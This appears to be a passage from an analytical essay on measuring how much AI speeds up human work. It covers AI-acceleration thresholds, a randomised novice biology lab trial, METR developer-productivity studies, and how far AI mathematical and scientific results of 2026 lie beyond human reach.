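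Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development. The 2025 version of its policy compared this pace with the average from early 2018 to early 2024, so AI would meet the threshold by compressing two years of such progress into one. Anthropic measured progress in effective training compute, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in method, and estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth in one would therefore be roughly a thousandfold (35<sup>2</sup> = 1,225). Google DeepMind asks whether AI progress has accelerated substantially from "historical rates", but doesn't give a number.

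The danger arises because, in Hutter's terms, the developer accelerates while its environment does not. Safety testers still need weeks to run a trial, and legislators may need years to pass a law. OpenAI says it set the threshold because new capabilities could appear faster than people can find and reduce the risks.

A threshold on the pace of progress has two weaknesses. First, it can confirm the danger only after the event. A company that produced a new generation every four weeks would have three within twelve weeks, before anyone could call the pace sustained. Second, the pace might double because a company bought twice as many chips, so the company still has to estimate how fast it would have advanced without AI.

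Anthropic can't estimate how much AI speeds up progress directly from its employees' productivity. In April 2026, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that technical staff estimated they were about four times as productive with the model as without any AI. Anthropic did not conclude that progress had quadrupled, or even doubled, because research also depends on things such as the computing power available for experiments.

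### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The baseline in a framework still has to be measured. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

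The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Firewalls blocked their access to AI, including AI summaries in search results, and they could read online forums but not ask for help. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

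Hong and colleagues announced in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five with the internet alone (6.6 per cent) completed it.

The result leaves open whether the models helped, hurt or made no difference. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That is compatible with AI having cut the success rate to about a quarter or having made success more than two and a half times as likely. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the difference between about 10 percentage points worse with AI and 7 points better.

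The range is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, a gap that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. At the 6.6 per cent rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a rate of about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17 per cent.

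Results on the separate tasks favour the AI group somewhat. In cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy over several days, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them.

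They then combined all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95 per cent range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had announced. The estimate makes a tenfold gain from mid-2025 models on such tasks look very unlikely, but it is compatible with a doubling.

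The eight-week deadline also matters here, because by then the AI group had gone further but had not finished more often. In a longer trial, the AI group might have completed more sequences, or the others might have caught up. Only the first result would show that AI gave novices an ability they would otherwise have lacked, rather than an earlier start.

### Developers who thought they were faster

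METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) randomised tasks instead of people. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Each programmer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between them mattered much less.

The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. They were working on code they already understood, where an assistant can help least, so the result doesn't apply to beginners or to unfamiliar projects. But it's a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, including those of Anthropic's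 staff.

METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first study now took 18 per cent less time with AI (with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and new recruits took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to the time either group took.

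METR thought that the true gain was probably larger, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose AI would halve the time a programmer needs for five of her ten tasks and make no difference to the rest. If she submits only the five that AI wouldn't speed up, the trial will find no gain. Randomisation can't correct this, because it happens after she has chosen what to submit. METR decided to redesign the study.

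### From more code to more software

Even an accurate measure of working time can overstate what the machine adds. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match.

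One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose coding is 36 per cent of the work on a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. Coding then takes 13 per cent of the original total and the other work still takes 64 per cent, so a release needs 77 per cent as much work as before. A team could produce 30 per cent more releases. These shares are invented to fit the result. The extra activity may also include code that nobody needed.

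The three measures capture different things. An employer who pays for code might count the activity, but a customer benefits only from software worth downloading. A similar gap between activity and results would explain why Anthropic's fourfold estimate need not mean that progress even doubled. For a safety assessment, the relevant output is the completed harm. If AI speeds up the planning of an attack but not the hardest practical step, much of the apparent uplift will not carry through to the completed attack.

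### What a trial of last year's models can miss

Trial results go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and participants had GPT-5 only in the trial's last weeks. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 5.2 per cent result is weak evidence of what novices could do with current ones.

The control group's results stay useful longer than the AI group's, since people without AI improve much more slowly than models do. Researchers could run the same tasks with a new model and use the old result to estimate how many people they need, but a strict comparison would still require a fresh control group. They could also give old and new models the same written tests and pay for another laboratory trial only when the gap in scores became large. Hong and colleagues call for continuous testing and warn against using their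 result as a worst-case estimate.

Another objection is that the novices may have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of sick cells might have got them a useful diagnosis. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did no better in cell culture, so lack of use can't be the whole explanation. On some tasks the models also made errors that a beginner could not recognise.

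If participants in a trial use the model badly, whether that is a flaw in the trial depends on whom the assessor is worried about. If the concern is an ordinary person with a chatbot, the difficulty of getting good answers helps protect the public, and the trial should include it. But a determined attacker might practise for months or pay someone who knows how to use the models, so OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the most that such an attacker could get out of a model. It treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

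An average can also hide large gains for a few people. Suppose AI gives one novice in a hundred an ability they would otherwise lack and does nothing for the rest. A group of 77 has a 46 per cent chance of containing no such person, and if it contains one, a single extra success won't stand out. Among 100,000 users, about a thousand would gain the ability. This is the most serious of the three objections for a danger that needs only one successful attacker.

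Hong and colleagues looked for groups that benefited more, such as people with better reasoning scores or more experience of AI, and found none. They could check this only for cell culture, where enough people had succeeded, and small groups make such checks weak. METR's design, in which each person works both with and without AI, gives more information about individuals. It suits programmers with many separate tasks, but a novice who has learned a laboratory technique with AI can't unlearn it to try again without AI. A better way to look for rare large gains is to recruit the people most likely to have them, such as skilled users of AI with a little training in the subject, and test them separately.

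### Testing people and AI together

Some researchers think evaluations should normally test people working with AI, and not only in tests for danger. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes *centaur evaluations*, in which people and AI solve tasks together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing AI alone against people alone encourages developers to build AI that replaces workers. It also points out that studies of dangerous uplift already test a person together with a machine, and that testing the model alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

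A model's score can also overstate how much it helps people. In the laboratory trial, models that had outscored experts on written questions gave novices at most a modest benefit. It's hard to predict from a model's score how well people will do with its help. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which a more accurate AI made a team less effective, because people found it harder to tell when the AI would be wrong. How people divide the work with the model also matters. In another study they cite, non-experts wrote closer to expert quality when a model commented on their drafts, while experts did worse when the model wrote the draft for them.

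For a first study, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using real faults in public software projects and comparing four conditions:

- a person alone
- an AI alone
- a person and an AI who work at the same time
- a person and an AI who take turns, for example with the person editing what the AI has drafted

For each condition, the researchers would record how many faults were repaired, how good the code was and how long the work took. They would also record how often people accepted bad suggestions or rejected good ones.

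Human trials take weeks and their results vary with the participants' skill and motivation, whereas a company can run an automatic test on a new model overnight. Kulveit and colleagues answer these objections by arguing that quick tests of the model alone can screen most versions, so only systems close to release need human participants. Between these stages, they would use AI programs that imitate human users, but they concede that these probably underrepresent tiredness, bias and the variety of real people. A simulated novice might also recognise a wrong answer that a real novice would follow, which would make it a poor guide to uplift.

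Their argument that new tests would lead companies to build more helpful AI is harder to assess, since companies also respond to what customers will pay for. But the proposed study would be useful even if it didn't change what companies build. Participants would solve a separate set of problems without AI before and after working with it, a check that the trials by METR and by Hong and colleagues lacked. If people who rely on an assistant lose some of their own skill, measured uplift will grow even when the assistant stays the same. Suppose programmers continue to repair 80 per cent of faults with AI, while their success without it falls from 40 to 20 per cent. The uplift would rise from 40 to 60 points only because the programmers had become worse at working without AI.

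## Which machine results come closest to being beyond human reach?

The results furthest beyond human reach are probably chess wins hundreds of moves long, which programs found by brute force and nobody can explain. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are more impressive but harder to judge, because some resolved questions that experts had failed to answer for decades, yet at least one was short enough to teach.

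For each result, we can ask whether people could have produced it without the machine, under the limits on time, tools and borrowed methods described earlier. We can also ask whether people can check it and whether they can learn the method.

### A proof too long to check by hand

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Francis Guthrie suggested it in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it 11 years later. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the theorem with about 1,200 hours of computer time.

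They reasoned that if any map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map, and it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer went through the ways of colouring the ring of regions around it and showed that the arrangement could not occur in a smallest map. A ring of 14 regions, the largest size they used, has 199,291 essentially different colourings. At a minute per colouring, a clerk would need about 3,300 hours for one such arrangement, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

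The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the four-color theorem were accepting a new kind of evidence, because none of them had read the whole proof. Later researchers reduced the list of arrangements to be checked to 633, still too many to check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that could be checked by a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

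Mathematicians understand why the method used to prove the four color theorem works, and Kempe's failed proof already contained some of its main ideas. The computer carried out a long series of routine checks, so "only faster" is a fair description of what it did. But people could not have finished those checks in any realistic amount of time, and in fifty years nobody has found a proof that people can check without a computer.

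### Chess wins that nobody can explain

An endgame database records the result of perfect play in every chess position with only a few pieces left. A program builds it backwards. It marks every checkmate, then every position where a player can checkmate on the next move, and continues until it finds no more wins. In 2012 researchers at Moscow State University completed a database for up to seven pieces, including the kings. In one position, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force mate against the best defence.

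A later seven-piece database covers about 424 trillion positions, which would take a person 13 million years to assess at one a second. Anyone can play through a win against one defence, but only a computer can confirm that every other defence fails.

People can learn some of what these databases contain. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat Ken Thompson's database within 50 moves, playing a queen against its rook. The starting position was winnable in 31 moves, but Browne failed. He then studied the ending and won a rematch on the fiftieth move.

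The longest wins are different because for long stretches the moves make no progress that a person can see, and the database gives the right move without a reason. After looking at a 262-move example, the Dutch writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would play such endings no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. A simple explanation may exist, but until somebody finds it, these wins fail all three tests, even though the program that produced them understands chess no better than Block's machine understands conversation.

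### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero's moves also puzzled experts, but some of its ideas turned out to be teachable. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines it chose from worse ones it had considered. Each pattern was treated as a possible concept and had to pass two tests. First, a weaker version of the network had to choose AlphaZero's moves more often after training on examples of the concept. Second, the concept had to be new, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did.

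Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

This suggests that the concepts lay within human reach, since the players learned them from examples alone. But there were four players and no comparison group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers had also discarded every concept that the weaker network couldn't learn, so the experiment can't show whether AlphaZero has other ideas that people would be unable to learn. It also doesn't show how long players would have taken to discover the taught concepts by themselves.

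### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were unsolved when Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) appeared. AI systems had already solved some of the problems on the list, but many of those were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 problems that Bloom chose because they seemed especially difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models worked without human guidance and had to write their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other models solved none.

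With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five. All the attempts cost more than $220,000. At $150,000 a year, that would employ a mathematician for about 18 months, or roughly a week per problem. Nobody has run that comparison, but few mathematicians would expect to settle five of these problems in those 18 months.

Astra's success rate varied sharply between problems. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but it solved two others only once in three attempts each. It never solved 63 problems, and it completed 172 attempts on 56 of them.

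One of its solutions proves the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. A tree is a connected graph without closed loops. The conjecture says that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines contains every tree with *k* points, provided *n* is at least *k*.

Astra's proof considers every order in which one could list the graph's points. For each order, it counts the points that a line joins to the first point on the list. Each point comes first in (*n* − 1)! orders, and a graph with *m* lines has 2*m* line-ends, so the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. A step-by-step argument shows that if some tree with *k* points is missing, the total can be at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Therefore

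2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!, which gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2.

A graph with more lines than that must contain the tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". People can follow the proof and could presumably have found it, but for 64 years they proved only special cases.

Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the size of the set. Astra showed that no such fraction exists. While working through the argument, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. His restatement is good evidence that he learned the idea as well as checked the steps. He considers another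 of the five proofs much harder and expects mathematicians to need some time to understand it.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### What became of the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group corresponds to one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9 per cent of the problems.

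OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

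Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, among the proofs that no computer has checked.

A proof in Lean does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof and found that the Lean code does not match the written argument. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, readers of the paper are not learning the proof that the computer checked.

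Some of the manuscripts are hard to learn anything from. The mathematician Melissa Lee, in an article that Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* republished, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it incomprehensible. That may reflect poor writing more than difficult ideas. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, gives a similar account from the number theorist Dongryul Kim. He said that a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

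The amount of earlier human effort also varies. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, found that the release settled 16 problems he had worked on for years, so neglect can't explain why those were open. But several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the other questions were so specialised that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If so, nobody had tried to answer those questions before.

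### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified it after checks with several independent programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

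Reading 17 million lines at a minute a line would take about 140 working years, which is longer than anyone's career. People therefore have to trust the checking programs, and they have good reason to. The core of Lean's checker is small, and programmers have written versions of it in different languages, so the same bug is unlikely to affect them all.

A proof's length doesn't show that it is beyond human understanding. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mainly because the code had to prove a known result from first principles. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has already compressed the Riemann proof to about 76,000 lines. At the same pace, a person could read that in under eight months, though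 shorter code is often denser.

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard points out in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody fully understands the proof yet. Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be.

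The mathematician Kit Yates thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in mathematics (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The proof is strong evidence that Alpöge and Claude together could do something people had not managed in 167 years. It is weaker evidence about Claude alone, because a mathematician chose the approach. The Erdős solutions are less famous but are clearer evidence of what a model can do alone, because nobody guided it.

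### An enzyme system and half a million lines of code

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a laboratory in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the laboratory is right, Claude should be compared with a biologist who reads the same findings. Claude may have added very little if those findings already included the main conclusion, but it made a real contribution if they contained puzzling measurements that it was the first to interpret. Even then, the laboratory might have reached the same interpretation a few months later. A dated record of what the laboratory knew and what it gave Claude could resolve much of the uncertainty about Claude's contribution.

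Software is a clearer case. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different language or system. In 2026, a port done with AI covered 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. A programmer who could port and test 200 lines a day would need about 2,700 working days, or nearly 11 years. Fifty such programmers could do it in about 11 weeks if they could divide the work cleanly.

Programmers know how to do this kind of work, and they can check the result by running both versions on the same inputs. The machine did it sooner, but speed may determine whether anyone does the work at all, as with police tracking.

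| Result | Could people have produced it in a realistic time? | Can people check it? | Can people learn the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | Not by any known method | Only with a computer | Yes |
| Longest chess endgame wins | No | Only with a computer | Not so far |
| AlphaZero's taught concepts | Unknown | Partly, by testing the moves | Probably |
| Erdős–Sós conjecture | Perhaps, but they had not in 64 years | Yes | Yes |
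| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Varies | Some by reading, about 42% of main results with Lean | Some, but others are unreadable so far |
| Riemann hypothesis | They had not in 167 years | Only with a computer | Not yet |
| Enzyme system | Probably, if the laboratory is right | Yes, by experiment | Probably |
| Code port | Yes, with a large team | Yes, by testing | Yes |

### Hard or merely neglected?

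The least certain answers in the table concern what people could have produced. Once a machine has solved a problem, nobody can observe what mathematicians would have found with the same effort. A problem's age is poor evidence of what they could have done, because the problem may have spent most of that time in a forgotten paper.

Suppose a specialist who works on a problem for a year has a 1 per cent chance of solving it. The chance that the problem is still open is 95 per cent after five such years of work, whether by one person or several, and less than 1 per cent after 500. A problem that has survived 500 years of specialists' work is therefore very likely harder than this one, while a problem that has survived only five may be no harder, even if both were posed in 1950.

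Published papers show only the minimum effort people have put into a problem, since people seldom publish their failures. A problem's fame is not a reliable measure of that effort either. Generations of mathematicians tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that many experts spent little time on it directly because they saw no promising way to begin.

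It would help to know how many specialists had seriously tried each problem, for how long and with which methods. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, another collection of open problems, raises this question about earlier AI successes. For its own problems, it gives rough estimates of how many mathematicians have made a serious attempt and how long an expert would need. These are guesses, but they are more informative than a date.

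Recent progress on a problem also matters, because it may mean that people were already close to solving it. OpenAI released ten results in August and said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

Independent work at the same time is stronger evidence that people were close. On the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on how related fluid equations can break down. They allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. After Alpöge announced his Riemann proof, Alessandro Masullo released his own, which he had derived by conventional means and described as incomplete. If somebody fills its gaps, the case that people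 needed the machine will be much weaker.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model did not solve. If they are about as old as the solved ones, and people had spent about as much effort on them, then age and past effort are poor indicators of how hard a problem is for the model.

An AI company could test whether people would have solved the same problems without AI. Before publishing several hundred solutions, it could choose fifty at random, leave them sealed with a trusted institution and pay specialists to work on those problems for two years without AI. The specialists would sometimes spend months on a problem that had already been solved, and two years is short for problems that have been open for sixty years. But the test would directly measure how many of the problems specialists could solve in that time, which we can now only guess.
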